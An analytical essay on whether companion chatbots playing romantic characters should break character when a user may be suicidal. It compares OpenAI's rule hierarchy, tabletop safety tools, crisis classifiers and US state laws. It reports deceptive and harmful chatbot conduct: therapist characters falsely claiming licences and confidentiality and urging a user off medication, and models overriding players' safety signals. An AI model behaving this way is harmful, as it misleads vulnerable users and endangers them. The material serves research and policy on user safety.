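In the Model Spec, its public rulebook for its models, OpenAI (2025) gives every rule a level of authority. Nobody outside the company can override a root rule. An operator, which the rulebook calls a developer, can override a developer-level default. Operators and users can both override a user-level default, but only with an explicit instruction. A guideline gives way even to context, so a request for a realistic pirate is enough to permit swearing. These are some of the rules in the version of October 2025 that bear on stepping out of character:

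| Rule | Level | Who can switch it off |
|---|---|---|
| Never encourage self-harm; urge a user in imminent danger to get help at once | Root | Nobody |
| Try to prevent imminent harm in the real world | Root | Nobody |
| Don't undermine the user's relationships with other people | Root | Nobody |
| On medical, legal or financial matters, disclaim professional status or recommend a professional | Developer | The operator |
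| Never change the subject or quit when a user raises their mental health | User | Operator or user, explicitly |
| Don't lie | User | Operator or user, explicitly |
| Don't pretend to be human or to have feelings | User | Operator or user, explicitly |
| Avoid excessive reminders of being an AI | Guideline | Operator or user, even by implication |

A character card therefore cannot cancel the duty to respond to danger. The self-harm rule also covers indirect hints. One of OpenAI's examples is a user who wonders whether everyone would be better off if they went away for good, which is close to what Adrian's user wrote. OpenAI's *Updating our Model Spec with teen protections* (2025) announced further principles for users aged 13 to 17.

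The self-harm rule sets out what the reply must convey but not whose voice should convey it. OpenAI's advice on formats suggests that the model should avoid a plain break. If a user demands a dangerous answer in iambic pentameter, OpenAI wants the refusal in iambic pentameter too, and marks a bare "I can't help with that" as a violation. The model should break the format only when it can't comply with the higher rule inside it. By analogy, it should drop Adrian's voice only if Adrian can't get the message across, and the two sides disagree about whether he can.

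An honest answer is less protected when a user sincerely asks who is speaking. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains that only explicit instructions can override truthfulness, so that the mood of a conversation doesn't change it. Weeks of romantic role-play therefore shouldn't weaken it. But "never admit you are an AI" is an explicit instruction, and under the published levels of authority it would override the defaults against lying and pretending to be human.

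OpenAI sets some limits on this. It warns operators that using a model to mislead people may break its usage policies, a separate set of rules for customers. For its own consumer products, such as ChatGPT, it promises that customization will not override any rule ranked above a guideline. It encourages companies that build on its models to do the same but doesn't require it, though the law may impose its own requirements.

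An instruction's priority also depends on where it appears. OpenAI lets a later message replace an earlier one at the same level. If a user types "never remind me you're an AI" in the chat and later sincerely asks whether they're talking to one, the later message should arguably take priority. But if the same instruction is in a character card that the platform sends as part of its own instructions, it outranks anything the user types. On a platform where users write the cards, a stranger's instruction could then override a sincere question from the person in the chat.

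OpenAI's general test for separating a sincere question from a line in the story is whether a reasonable user would expect the truth. If not, an untrue statement isn't a lie, and OpenAI gives role-play as an example. The model still has to predict what the particular user expects. Supporters of the plain break would probably want OpenAI to make it a root rule that the model answers truthfully about being an AI, and to specify that the model must give urgent help in its own voice.

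### A user who built the fiction

Someone who wrote Adrian's character card already knows he is an AI and may resent being told. In a crisis, though, the model says it is an AI so that the user knows who is asking them about suicide.

The user may also have been in a very different state of mind when they set up the story. Whiteside describes overwhelming suicidal thoughts as an altered state of consciousness, in which people can make permanent decisions they would never otherwise make. They are unlikely to feel the same way in a few days, or even hours. Supporters can argue that asking for an uninterrupted story while calm doesn't settle what the user would want in that state.

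Sometimes the fiction is part of the danger. Whiteside told Frances that suicidal people share scripts online for creating an AI therapist, "Harry" in her example, who is instructed never to refer them to professionals or other outside help. She would have the chatbot refuse the role at the start, explain that it is a machine, and help the user work out whom they could talk to. Anyone who writes such a script knows that Harry is software, so the scripts show that knowing a character is fictional doesn't make a user safe. Adrian is a different case, because his user asked for a romance, not for a therapist who keeps other people away.

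This defence gives little support for unprompted disclosure to a user who already knows that Adrian is an AI, and supporters lose little by giving up such disclosure. They disagree more about how often to repeat the reminder in a crisis. Whiteside wants it every time suicidal thoughts come up, whereas OpenAI warns that users may find such reminders condescending. In its rulebook, OpenAI rejects a reply to a sad user that opens by explaining that the chatbot is a language model without feelings. Giving the reminder once, in the same message that asks about suicide, would partly satisfy both Whiteside and OpenAI.

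### "Are you real?"

Suppose the heroine touches Adrian's sleeve on the stairs and asks, "Are you real?" She may suspect that he is a ghost. Gausen and colleagues' distinction between facts about the system and roles it can play doesn't settle what the question means, because "real" could refer to either.

A strict supporter of this view would have the model answer, "I'm an AI playing Adrian. Shall we go on?" One interruption that short probably wouldn't ruin the scene, but in a ghost story the question might come up every evening.

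Another possibility is an answer that fits both readings. OpenAI says that a model asked whether the tooth fairy is real should reply that some people believe in her and some don't, since a parent may be asking with a child listening. That approach works poorly for Adrian. A vague answer about the tooth fairy protects a listener's harmless belief, but here the person asking might be the one with the mistaken belief.

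A more workable rule would let the model stay in character when the scene plainly explains the question. The model would break character if the user mentions AI or humans, has just been talking about their own life, or asks again after an in-story answer. Someone who repeats the question probably wanted an answer from outside the story. This rule gives up some of the certainty that made the strict version attractive, because the model must again judge whether the question is sincere and will sometimes get it wrong. But a strict rule triggered by particular words would also miss the indirect questions that most people in *RealityTest* preferred.

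### A false alarm in a tragic scene

Suppose a user is writing the heroine's farewell letter, and it is the best thing they have written in weeks. The model stops the story to ask whether they are thinking about suicide. They aren't, and the interruption spoils the scene.

Errors of this kind are unavoidable, since even clinicians can't predict suicide with any certainty. Saltz and Leibowicz quote Robert Litman, a founder of the first suicide prevention centre, who estimated that of every hundred people at high risk, three or four would die by suicide over the next couple of years. The strongest predictor is past behaviour, which most AI systems can't access. Most breaks in character will therefore interrupt people who were not going to die by suicide, though some of them may be suffering and glad to be asked about it.

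Supporters can reply that the model shouldn't break character over sad content alone. OpenAI describes a model watching a kitchen through a camera, which should keep quiet when the cook walks away from a lit stove and speak up when black smoke rises from the pan. By the same reasoning, the model would stay in character for a farewell letter in a tragedy, but break character when something from outside the story appears, such as a real job the user has just lost or a letter that switches from the heroine's name to the user's own. OpenAI's self-harm rule similarly covers ambiguous statements that come with concerning details.

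The break can also be short. In Belli and colleagues' rubric, the criterion of guiding the user to human care no longer applies once the user has denied having suicidal thoughts, so the model can ask, accept a "no" and return to the letter.

Accepting a "no" is a problem because some users have reasons to give a false one. Saltz and Leibowicz report that some people avoid helplines because they fear being held in a psychiatric ward against their will. Adrian's user may also fear losing the character. A novelist who writes a heroine's death every night may be asked the question repeatedly, and the effect depends on how people react to interruptions.

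### What training would have to teach

Written rules don't guarantee any of this. OpenAI acknowledges that training can teach behaviour that conflicts with its rulebook, and that a model can give the right replies in training for reasons that fail in new situations. It also promises not to train models to increase time on site when that doesn't benefit users, but this promise doesn't bind a companion company that trains a model further on its own users' behaviour.

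A developer who wanted plain breaks would have to exempt the justified ones from the fidelity and engagement scores. The training would also have to reward a good response after the break, because a model can leave the story promptly and then only recite a phone number. Belli and colleagues' questions could help with this. Their judge reads only the chatbot's words, not pop-ups or anything else on the screen, which suits a view that relies entirely on what the model says.

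The training conversations would have to take place inside stories, because Khursheed and colleagues' results suggest that a chatbot that answers plain questions about suicide well might not respond as well during a romantic role-play. Some should also be long. Belli and colleagues recommend at most 30 turns and treat each conversation separately, but Adrian's user may have mentioned something important three weeks earlier.

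The model would also need plenty of practice at staying in character. Claude Haiku 4.5 already broke character often in Ghate and colleagues' villain test, and training that rewarded only breaks could make this habit worse. Only 10 of Belli and colleagues' 100 personas are users at no risk, which gives 20 conversations at the recommended two each. If a model never broke character needlessly in those 20, its true rate of false alarms could still be as high as 14%, at the 95% confidence level. Lowering that limit to 1% would take about 300 harmless conversations with no false alarms, and many of them should be tragedies.

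## The view that limits can be set inside the story

When the model breaks character over a false alarm, it spoils a harmless scene. Supporters of the in-story redirect think the model can usually avoid this by having the character respond instead. People in stories often turn each other down, change the subject and ask what is wrong, so Adrian can do the same without stopping the island story. The user is also already talking to Adrian, and someone who came to him because no one else was listening might answer his question but close a panel from the app. Because a redirect disrupts the scene so little, the model can use one on a faint suspicion, well before it has enough evidence to justify stopping the story. Training may also favor redirects, which earned the highest reward over a wide middle range of safety weights in the earlier worked example.

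### What parents and psychologists asked for

Yu, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Principles of Safe AI Companions for Youth*, asked American adults what a companion should do when a teenager's conversation with it becomes risky. They interviewed 26 people. Five took part in a pilot, and the main study had eight parents and 13 experts in developmental psychology. Anyone with a relevant degree could count as an expert, and four of the 13 finished only part of the study.

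The interviewees judged excerpts from real conversations. Eleven Character.AI users aged 13 to 21 had donated 253 chat logs, from which the researchers chose eight excerpts. Most people in the main study read four and commented as they went, over two to three hours. In one excerpt, a young user and Percy Jackson, the hero of a series of fantasy novels, wake up together and talk about keeping it secret. Twelve readers could accept this kind of romance for teenagers under some conditions, such as a character of a similar age and nothing explicit, while six thought it wrong for anyone under 18.

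The experts agreed more on how to end a scene that had gone too far. They disliked "hard stops", in which the AI refuses to continue, because they expected these to frustrate teenagers or make them curious enough to look elsewhere. They preferred "soft stops", which redirect the story. One expert, the parent of a teenager, called a line like "I cannot proceed any further" a buzzkill. In her version, Percy quickly buttons his shirt, remembers that he "must stand by his masculine honor" and leaves the bedroom.

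The study records what adults think would work. Yu and colleagues interviewed no teenagers and didn't test soft stops with any, and the paper doesn't report how many participants preferred soft stops. The sample was also small and self-selected. The adults may be right that a flat refusal sends teenagers elsewhere, but after a soft stop, a teenager might just as easily follow Percy out of the bedroom and continue the scene in the corridor.

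The interviewees didn't expect the characters to do everything. Some proposed a "lobby character", a neutral AI host who belongs to no story and meets the user between conversations. The host might appear in a pop-up after an intense scene, or a character might time out after a set period and hand the user back to the host. It would ask how the conversation had gone and whether the user would like to talk to someone else. This is a kind of outside notice, and it would let Percy stay in character because a different speaker would handle the reflection. Yu and colleagues also suggest that the companion could take this role, but the user would then lose the one speaker who is clearly outside the fiction.

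### Writing the refusal

A soft stop needs a reason that the character would have, such as Percy's honour or Adrian's need to tend a lamp. A mafia boss who suddenly developed scruples would be nearly as jarring as one who said "As an AI...", so he needs a different reason, perhaps a phone call he has to take.

The model can also change the scene. *Safety Cards*, from the games convention Big Bad Con, includes the veil, a fade to black after which the event remains part of the story but nobody describes it further. Or the character can ask a question. One of Yu and colleagues' experts wanted a character in a first romance to stop and ask, "What are you comfortable with right now?" Unlike the phone call, a question gives the user a say and may help the model learn something about them.

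Anthropic's developer guide *Keep Claude in character* recommends listing common scenarios and the expected responses in the prompt, so that the model can handle them without breaking character. A developer could therefore specify in Adrian's card how he responds when a user talks about leaving the world.

Some evidence on technique comes from *Narrative Adherence in LLM-driven Games* (Jørgensen and Tharmabalan, 2025), which describes an AI game master that has to keep players within a prewritten adventure. One agent decides whether the player's action is allowed and gives a reason, and another writes that decision into the story. Twelve experienced role-players finished the adventure and then replayed three moments in which they attempted something the plot couldn't permit, such as getting past a barrier without solving its puzzle. They rated four responses to each attempt from −3 (inappropriate)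 to 3 (appropriate).

| Response | Average rating |
|---|---|
| Flat denial | −2.03 |
| More information about the situation | 1.67 |
| Another character objects | 1.94 |
| Consequences within the world | 2.19 |

Nobody chose flat denial as their favourite in any of the three scenes, and one player said that it "makes me want to do the bad thing more". That matches what Yu and colleagues' interviewees feared. But the flat denials were also part of the fiction, like a door that doesn't budge, and they gave no reason. The players mainly complained about the missing reason, which a chatbot can give just as well by plainly breaking character as by speaking through a character.

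The most popular technique would also be risky as a safety measure. It often showed players a vision of what their forbidden action would lead to, so they experienced the action before it was undone. This is harmless when the forbidden action is skipping a puzzle, but if the user has asked for a sexual scene that the model shouldn't write, the model would have to write that scene to show the vision.

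### Signals that players agree on

People who role-play with each other have had to solve a similar problem, and they use some of their solutions before play begins. The Strong National Museum of Play's *Keeping the Adventure Fun for Everyone* describes groups whose members anonymously list topics they won't allow in the game, without giving reasons. During play, many groups use the X-Card. Stavropoulos explains in *Safety Tools for Simulations and Role-Playing Games* that the card lies in the middle of the table and anyone can tap it, without saying why, to have the group edit out whatever was happening.

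Live-action role-players, who act out their characters in person, also need a way to stop at once. Koljonen (2020), in *Larp Safety Design Fundamentals*, recalls that Finnish players used the English word "hold", which no one would say by accident in a game played in Finnish or Swedish. Everyone within earshot repeats the word and stops. At Treasure Trap, a live role-play group at Durham University, "Time Out!" suspends the fiction. Only a referee can restart it with "Time In!", after a warning that lets players return to roughly where they were standing. Another call, "Glasses!", is for anyone whose glasses have been knocked off.

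Stopping a whole room is embarrassing, though. Gnome Stew's *Are you crying for real or just pretending* reports that players rarely call "Cut", which halts the scene, and that calling it can be a nightmare for someone with social anxiety. The same tradition has a milder word, "Brake", for easing off. Koljonen also describes exits that fit the plot. In a prison game, a player could leave a cell at any time, with the explanation that the warden had sent for their character. In the Spanish game *Conscience*, players with android characters could say "battery low".

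"Battery low" is the best precedent for an in-story redirect, since the story stays intact and everyone still learns that a real person needs to leave. But it works only because the players learned the phrase beforehand. When Adrian puts down his lamp, the user can't know that this means anything. A developer could fix this by telling users at the start that whenever Adrian puts down the lamp, his next question is for them and not for the heroine. Nobody seems to have tested this with a companion.

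Koljonen's advice suggests how setting limits inside the story might fail. Players need to practise a signal before the game, or they probably won't use it. An unused signal is worse than none because it makes people feel safer than they are. Discreet signals also work badly when players are stressed or inattentive, and a designer in doubt should choose a more intrusive one. A companion chatbot's user has no other players to embarrass, so one of the main reasons for discretion is missing.

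Most of these signals also work only if the person who wants to stop gives them. A model can be given a safeword, though two of the three models in Ghate and colleagues' villain test often overrode the player's safety signals, and a user in despair may not use one. With the "OK check-in", another player starts the exchange. A player who sees someone crying, and can't tell whether it is acting, makes the OK sign at them. The other person answers with a thumb up, a thumb down or a level hand. The level hand counts as a thumb down, because many people in distress will admit only to feeling "meh". At one game, the suggested next step was to offer to walk the person to a separate room, where an organiser was waiting.

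One player gives another the OK sign while the scene carries on around them. A chatbot that copied this would plainly break character for one line, which supporters of either view could probably accept.

### Unwanted romance and violence

The redirect works best when the model only has to withhold or change something. If a user is tired of a fight scene, for example, the model can end the fight by having a ship arrive, without mentioning content rules. *Negotiating Digital Identities with AI Companions* (2026), a study of posts by Character.AI users, found that some users already correct a character who crosses a content boundary while staying immersed themselves. Wording matters too. Among the 22 people interviewed for *Beyond Compliance* (2026), willingness to accept an AI's refusal to help with creative writing depended partly on the refusal's tone and figurative language.

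Setting limits inside the story becomes difficult when the user wants a scene the model shouldn't write. In a romance, a reluctant lover is an obstacle for the plot to overcome, so the user may take Percy's exit as an invitation to try harder. If the user writes that the heroine catches him at the door, his excuse no longer works, but the model still has to stick to its decision. After the third attempt, it would be simpler and more honest for the model to say in its own voice that it won't write the scene.

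Redirects are also easy to miss when researchers count refusals. *Persistent Personas?* (2025) counts only explicit refusals and scores a digressive or character-driven answer as an attempt to respond, so it would probably score Percy's exit as compliance. A developer relying on such a count could conclude that a character sets no limits when it does so politely.

### A character who can't say what it is

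Redirects within the story work badly for disclosure, because Adrian can't truthfully say what he is while staying in character. *INTIMA* (2025), a test of how chatbots behave as companions, lists several ways to maintain a boundary. One is to send the user to other people, which Adrian can do by asking about the sister on the mainland. Another is to resist being treated as human, which he can't do as a lighthouse keeper. A third is to admit that a chatbot can't replace a trained professional. A doctor character could tell the user to see a doctor in their own town, but if he admitted he had no licence, the user might think it was a plot twist.

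Even a character who is an AI within the story has this problem. A starship's computer that says "I'm an AI" is telling the truth, but the user may take the line as only the character speaking. One of Yu and colleagues' excerpts shows how easily the story and the real conversation can be confused. According to their summary, a young user asked a chatbot playing Michael Myers, the masked killer of the *Halloween* films, to "drop character mask". The model could stay in the story by having Myers take off his mask, but that wouldn't help a user who wanted to know what was behind the character.

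A riddling answer, such as "I'm only a voice and a lamp," would not correct a user who is mistaken about the chatbot's identity, much like the vague answer about the tooth fairy. The view is stronger if it excludes sincere questions about identity, which can be answered by plainly breaking character or by a notice outside the story.

### When the user may be in danger

Stavropoulos says the X-Card is not a safeword, and that once a game has triggered someone's trauma, "it's not about editing, it's about helping people". An in-story redirect works well for editing the story, but it can help a user in distress only if they don't reply in character.

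The experts in Yu and colleagues' study wanted characters to ask more questions. They criticised chatbots that kept chatting after a young user had hinted at pain, and one wanted the character to say that the user seemed to have been hurt by others and ask what had happened. Adrian could do that. But for an open mention of suicide, the experts wanted help from outside the story. One would suggest a hotline after a fleeting mention and notify parents if it became a pattern, and another would report any mention, as a counsellor would. The study offers the best support for soft stops, but its experts didn't recommend relying on them when a user openly mentions suicide.

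The best reply uses both methods in order. If the user says openly that they are thinking about suicide, the model breaks character at once. If the line is ambiguous, Adrian asks about it first, and the model breaks character only if another worrying sign follows.

The result depends on how often users in each group give a second sign. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 1,000 users each write an ambiguous line, and 50 of them are describing real danger in their own lives. After Adrian's question, 80% of the users in danger give a second sign, and so do 10% of the others. If the model breaks character only after a second sign, it interrupts 95 harmless scenes instead of 950, but it never breaks character for 10 of the 50 users in danger.

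Suppose, as before, that leaving one of those users without help is as bad as interrupting 1,000 harmless scenes. Assume also that the short delay does no harm. If a plain break is only one percentage point more likely than a redirect to get the user to help, breaking at once does more harm than good, but waiting for a second sign does more good than harm. If it is ten points more likely, breaking at once is slightly better than waiting, unless more than about 83% of the users in danger give a second sign.

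Nobody has measured that percentage for companions. The percentage also depends on what Adrian asks. "Is the sea keeping you awake?" leads naturally to another line of dialogue, but "What did you eat today?" is harder to answer as the heroine without inventing something.

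## The view that something other than the character should step out

A plain break and a question from Adrian both depend on the model that plays him. It has to detect that the user may be in danger while it is writing a love scene, then respond in a way its training may have penalised. Supporters of an outside notice would give that job to a separate system in the app, which would read the conversation and message the user when necessary while Adrian stayed in character.

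### Why separate the two jobs

A separate classifier avoids the conflict between immersion and safety that arises in training the character. Its developer can train it solely to distinguish real danger from fiction, and its output doesn't have to continue the romance. The developer can also count its misses and false alarms before release, and can replace it without changing Adrian's personality.

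Character cards also matter less. If a stranger has written "never admit you are an AI" into Adrian's card, the app can still show a notice, because the instruction only affects the model that plays Adrian. On a platform with millions of user-made characters, one system can cover all of them.

Long conversations give another reason to separate the jobs. *No license required* (Hengesbach and Winters, 2026) describes how two American consumer groups tested five popular therapist and psychiatrist characters on Character.AI. One researcher played an adult who was unhappy with their antidepressants and exchanged roughly 100 to 200 messages with each character. At the 48th message of one conversation, the user wondered about stopping the medication, and the therapist character asked whether they had talked to their doctor. Fifteen messages later, it called the same wish brave. It eventually gave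 the user a plan for coming off the drug and encouraged them to set the doctor's advice aside. A second character also gave the user a plan.

Five conversations are too few to show how often this happens, but OpenAI acknowledged in August 2025 that its safeguards can become less reliable in long exchanges. A classifier that judged each part of the chat separately would not have sixty sympathetic messages of its own to stay consistent with. It would still need some memory to catch what the user said three weeks ago.

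### From a score to a locked screen

The classifier scores each message, or each recent stretch of conversation, for how likely the user is to be in danger. If the score is above a threshold, the software can show a banner, lock the screen, bring in a second AI agent or hand the conversation to a person.

Suppose a platform has 100,000 conversations a day, and the user is in danger in 100 of them. At a low threshold, a classifier might detect 95 of those 100 and wrongly flag 5% of the rest, or about 5,000 conversations. At a high threshold, it might detect 70 and wrongly flag 0.2% of the rest, or about 200.

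It may be worth showing a banner to 5,000 users who don't need it, because they can ignore it. Locking all of them out of their stories would be hard to defend, and few companies could find enough trained staff to talk to them. A sensible system would therefore use the low threshold for showing the banner and the high one for locking the story or bringing in a trained person.

A second agent is a middle option between the banner and the human. It could open its own window, say that it is an AI and not Adrian, ask the user about suicide, and keep talking. This would address Saltz and Leibowicz's concern that ending a conversation can abandon someone in crisis. Some of Yu and colleagues' interviewees proposed a lobby character, which could serve as this agent if an alarm could bring it in mid-scene.

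The separation doesn't remove the commercial pressure, because somebody at the company still chooses the thresholds. A team that judges each release by how much people chat has a reason to set them high.

### A game that stops itself

The stress-relief game described in *A Generative AI Driven Interactive Narrative Serious Game for Stress Relief* puts part of this design into practice. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 plays a gentle virtual therapist and scores each of the player's answers:

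score = gate × difficulty × min(evaluation, 10), where evaluation = 1 + F × (C + E + P)

The gate is 0 if the answer contains clearly high-risk content, such as signs of self-harm, and 1 otherwise. Difficulty is 0.8, 1 or 1.2, depending on the question. F is 0 if the answer is off-topic or careless and 1 otherwise. C, E and P, each scored from 0 to 5, measure how well the player rethinks a negative thought, how engaged they are, and how much they have improved since the previous round.

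The evaluation never drops below 1, so the lowest ordinary score is 0.8. Only the gate can produce the zero that ends the game and opens the warning window, so a bored player who types one word can't trigger it by accident.

The separation is only partial, however. GPT-5.2 returns the therapist's next line, the scores and a safety flag together in one structured reply, and the game software acts on the flag. The window's message is separate from the character's lines, but the window opens only if the model playing the character sets the flag. If the model misreads the player, the window may not open. This matters less here than it would in a companion, because the developer used a standard model with instructions and didn't train it for immersion. The instructions also tell the model to ignore any request from the player to override the safety rules.

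Twenty students took part in the trial, none with a diagnosed mental illness, and ten of them played for 14 days. The trial showed that the design can run, but the paper doesn't report how often the safety mode started, so it's unclear whether the design detects people in danger. Ending the game also ends the conversation, when the player may not be ready to contact a hospital.

### What the law requires

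American states have mostly based their rules for companion chatbots on notices like these. *Chatbot laws* (Eichen and Leong, 2026) counted eleven states with chatbot laws in June 2026, and *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker* (Gluck and Fryc, 2026) lists Hawaii's as signed since then. All twelve laws apply to the operator, the organisation that makes the chatbot available to the public, regardless of which company built the underlying model.

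The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025) contains California's duties. For New York, the New York State Senate's *Section 1702* (2025) covers notices, and Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1701* gives the text of the crisis duty. Gluck's *Comparison of Chatbot Laws* (2026) sets out the Oregon and Washington laws clause by clause.

| Law | Who must get an AI notice, and when | Crisis protocol | Enforcement |
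|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 243, in force since January 2026 | Any user, if a reasonable person would be misled into thinking the chatbot human. Known minors always, with a reminder and a suggested break every three hours | A notice that refers the user to crisis services; evidence-based methods for measuring suicidal ideation | Injured users can sue for their losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater |
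| New York, in force since November 2025 | Every user, at the start (at most once a day) and every three hours | Reasonable efforts to detect suicidal ideation or self-harm; a notice that refers the user to crisis services | The attorney general can seek up to $15,000 a day |
| Oregon SB 1546, from January 2027 | Any user, if a reasonable person would believe the chatbot human. Likely minors always, with a reminder and a suggested break every three hours | A referral and link to the 988 helpline; further intervention if the user goes on expressing suicidal thoughts | Users can sue for $1,000 per violation |
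| Washington HB 2225, from January 2027 | Every user, at the start and every three hours; minors every hour | Automated or human responses that refer the user to crisis services; covers eating disorders | Users can sue under the state's Consumer Protection Act |

Mitrani reports the New York penalties in *New York’s AI Companion Safeguard Law Takes Effect* and adds that the law doesn't expressly let users sue. The Oregon damages come from Orrick's *2026 State Chatbot Laws* (2026).

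An adult in California may never see a notice, because the law requires one only if a reasonable person would be misled. Skadden's *New California ‘Companion Chatbot’ Law Imposes Disclosure, Safety Protocol and Annual Reporting* (2025) points out that the law doesn't explain how to apply that test, and suggests that companies show the notice anyway to be safe. An earlier draft, which a California Assembly committee analysed in July 2025, would have required notices for everybody at the start and every three hours. It would also have required operators to take reasonable steps to stop a chatbot from encouraging more use. The final law contains neither rule, so it regulates what operators must add around the engagement reward but not the reward itself.

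According to MultiState's *Trends in State AI Companion Chatbot Laws* (2026), Colorado, Iowa and Rhode Island require a reminder every three hours for all users, while Idaho and Nebraska require one only for minors. Connecticut, like Washington, requires one every three hours for adults and every hour for minors. Gluck and Fryc list the same intervals for Georgia, but MultiState lists three hours for all users there.

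The definitions also affect which characters the rules cover. New York and Oregon define a companion partly by whether it remembers earlier conversations and asks unprompted questions about emotions. A character that did neither might fall outside both laws, even in a romantic story. California exempts characters in video games only if they can't discuss subjects such as mental health or self-harm, so a game like the stress-relief one couldn't use that exemption.

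California has since gone further for children. Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 1119 on 10 September 2026. It makes operators either determine every user's age or give everyone the protections for minors, as Eichen and Leong (2026) explain in *Adam's Law*. *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media* (Lecher, 2026) reports that the package of child-safety bills he signed also limits chatbot sessions. SB 1119 closes a gap in SB 243, which protects only users whom the operator knows to be minors. But an operator that would rather not check ages might now show adults notices designed for children.

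In December 2025, China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration, released draft rules on human-like AI services for public comment. The draft called for a person to take over the conversation when a user explicitly raised suicide or self-harm, and for a reminder to take a break after two hours of continuous use. The proposal went well beyond the American pattern of showing the user a referral.

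### Whose words the laws govern

Nearly all of these duties fall on the operator and don't specify who or what must deliver the message. New York's notice can be given "verbally or in writing", so a banner would be enough. Washington allows crisis responses to be automated or to come through a human.

Oregon's wording comes closer to requiring the character itself to speak. Operators must "cause" the companion to make its disclosure to minors, and the crisis protocol must require "a companion" to provide the referral. But Oregon defines a companion as a system, and a panel in the app is arguably part of that system, so Adrian probably wouldn't have to say anything himself.

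Where the laws do govern what the character says, they mostly prohibit statements rather than require them. In Washington, operators must take reasonable measures to stop a chatbot from claiming to be human, even when a user asks, or otherwise contradicting the notice. Gluck cites the same section for this rule as for the notices for minors, so the rule may not protect adults. In Oregon, operators must prevent characters from simulating romantic interest in minors or emotional dependence on them, according to MultiState's *Pacific Northwest States Pass Companion Chatbot Legislation*. Since July 2026, Tennessee has barred AI systems from presenting themselves as licensed mental health professionals, Orrick reports.

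This pattern fits the view that something other than the character should step out. An operator could comply with most of these laws without ever having Adrian speak as an AI, as long as he never insists that he is a man.

### What the platforms do

Character.AI has used several measures outside the character itself. When Hengesbach and Winters tested it, a line below the text box in every chat said that the character was an AI and that users should "treat everything it says as fiction". Therapist and psychiatrist characters carried an extra warning that they were not real people or licensed professionals, but it disappeared as soon as the user began typing.

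Under the app's permanent disclaimer, users are not supposed to rely on anything in the chat as fact or advice. This is a problem if the character handles a crisis, because the disclaimer also covers any helpline number Adrian gives in his own voice. Putting the number in a panel outside the chat avoids this problem.

Character.AI announced in October 2024 that certain phrases about self-harm or suicide would trigger a pop-up with the American suicide helpline. It took its most drastic measure on 25 November 2025, ending open-ended chat for users under 18 after several families had sued. Neither the character nor the classifier then has to decide when to interrupt, because there is no conversation. But those users also lose whatever comfort they found there, and the ban works only if the company can tell who is under 18.

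Meta relies more on the message filters that Nie and colleagues describe, which block dangerous messages but don't offer help. Companies should become easier to compare, because California, Oregon and Washington require operators to publish their crisis protocols.

A channel outside the chat can also extend the role-play. After their test, Hengesbach and Winters received emails from the platform with subject lines such as "Therapy bot sent you a message", which led back to a new message from the character. A separate channel helps only if the company uses it to speak as itself.

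### A character who contradicts the banner

Below the line about fiction, the characters in Hengesbach and Winters's test made claims that a real therapist might make. One falsely said it was licensed. Another said it had been in a similar position with medication. When the researcher asked whether they would share what they were told, all five said the conversation was confidential, although Character.AI's terms gave the company wide rights to use what people typed.

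The user then sees a small, unchanging line of text that contradicts a character who has been answering them warmly for an hour. Many people would probably trust the character more, at least about something as specific as a promise of confidentiality.

Supporters can answer that the company should make the character consistent with the notice. The software can add the notice to the model's instructions. If the model drafts several replies at each turn, the software can also discard any in which the character claims to be human, licensed or bound by confidentiality. Washington's rule is broadly in line with this approach. But this answer is a partial concession, because the company is no longer leaving the character entirely alone.

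It also leaves a gap. If Adrian can't claim to be human and doesn't say that he is an AI, he has to dodge the question, and a user who sincerely wants to know learns nothing. The app could fill the gap by showing a short notice beside the chat when the user asks "Are you human?", saying that Adrian is an AI, while Adrian replies as a lighthouse keeper would. This would probably interrupt a ghost story less than having Adrian break character, though the app would still have to judge what the user means by "Are you real?"

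The same care is needed after a crisis panel closes, so that Adrian doesn't immediately resume talking about the weather. The software could hold back Adrian's next line until the user has responded to the panel, or give the model the panel's question. Adrian could then be gentle without explaining why.

### Notices that people stop reading

Suppose someone spends an hour with Adrian every evening. In New York, they would see 365 notices a year, all as they open the app, when they are least likely to be confused about what Adrian is. The three-hour reminder would never appear. If they talked for half the night, a reminder would appear after three hours, but they may not notice a message they have read hundreds of times. Gluck also notes that California's law doesn't specify how long a pause must be to restart the three-hour count.

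If the notice is only meant to disclose that Adrian is an AI, it may not matter much that users ignore it because they know what it says. The harder case is a person who knows this during the day but half forgets it at two in the morning. A familiar line of text seems a weak remedy for that.

Habituation does more damage to crisis notices. With the invented numbers above, 98% of the alarms at the low threshold are false. A novelist who writes tragedies might close the panel every evening, and would probably close it just as quickly on an evening when the alarm was correct. Making the crisis panel look nothing like the scheduled reminders would help somewhat, because users who had learned to ignore the reminders would be less likely to ignore the panel too. Oregon's law could also help, because it requires the operator to do more when a user keeps expressing suicidal thoughts after the first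 referral. The law doesn't specify what, but a second agent that asks a question would be harder to dismiss by reflex than the same panel again.

Lawmakers have been more reluctant to require a stop. Gluck and Fryc list AB 1988, a California bill with a "crisis interruption pause", as inactive.

### Signals that the classifier misses

A pop-up that responds to certain phrases would probably miss the user who wrote "I just want to leave it and be with you," because the message has none of the obvious words. ZwillGen, the law firm where Eichen and Leong work, says California's requirement of evidence-based methods suggests that simple keyword filtering won't be enough. But a better classifier still has to decide whether a line of romantic dialogue is about the user's real life, and it faces the same ambiguity as the model playing Adrian.

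The public may not learn how often classifiers fail. From July 2027, California's operators must report each year how many crisis referrals they issued, and Oregon and Washington also require operators to publish a count. These counts leave out users who needed a referral and didn't get one, so a low number could mean that few users were in danger or that the system missed users who were.

A classifier's miss does the most harm if the company has trained the character to leave every crisis to the classifier. At the high threshold in the example, 30 of the 100 users in danger would then get no help from either. If the model playing Adrian also detected danger in half of those 30 cases, the number would fall to 15. The real improvement would probably be smaller, because both systems would tend to miss the same ambiguous lines.

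The stress-relief game suggests a way to combine them. Its model raises a flag in a hidden field, so the character doesn't have to say anything about it. A companion app could give its model the same field and open the panel whenever either the model or the classifier raised a flag. If the fidelity score covered only the visible reply, the flag wouldn't lower it, and the model could flag a risk to the user and still be rewarded for keeping Adrian's voice. But the panel might make the user leave the app, so a developer who rewarded continued chatting would have to make sure the model wasn't penalized for flags that ended the chat.

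## The view that adults may choose unbroken immersion

An adult user may know that Adrian is software and ask for a story without interruptions. Some people think the app should then leave the story alone until the user asks to stop, rather than step in with a plain break, a question from Adrian or a crisis panel.

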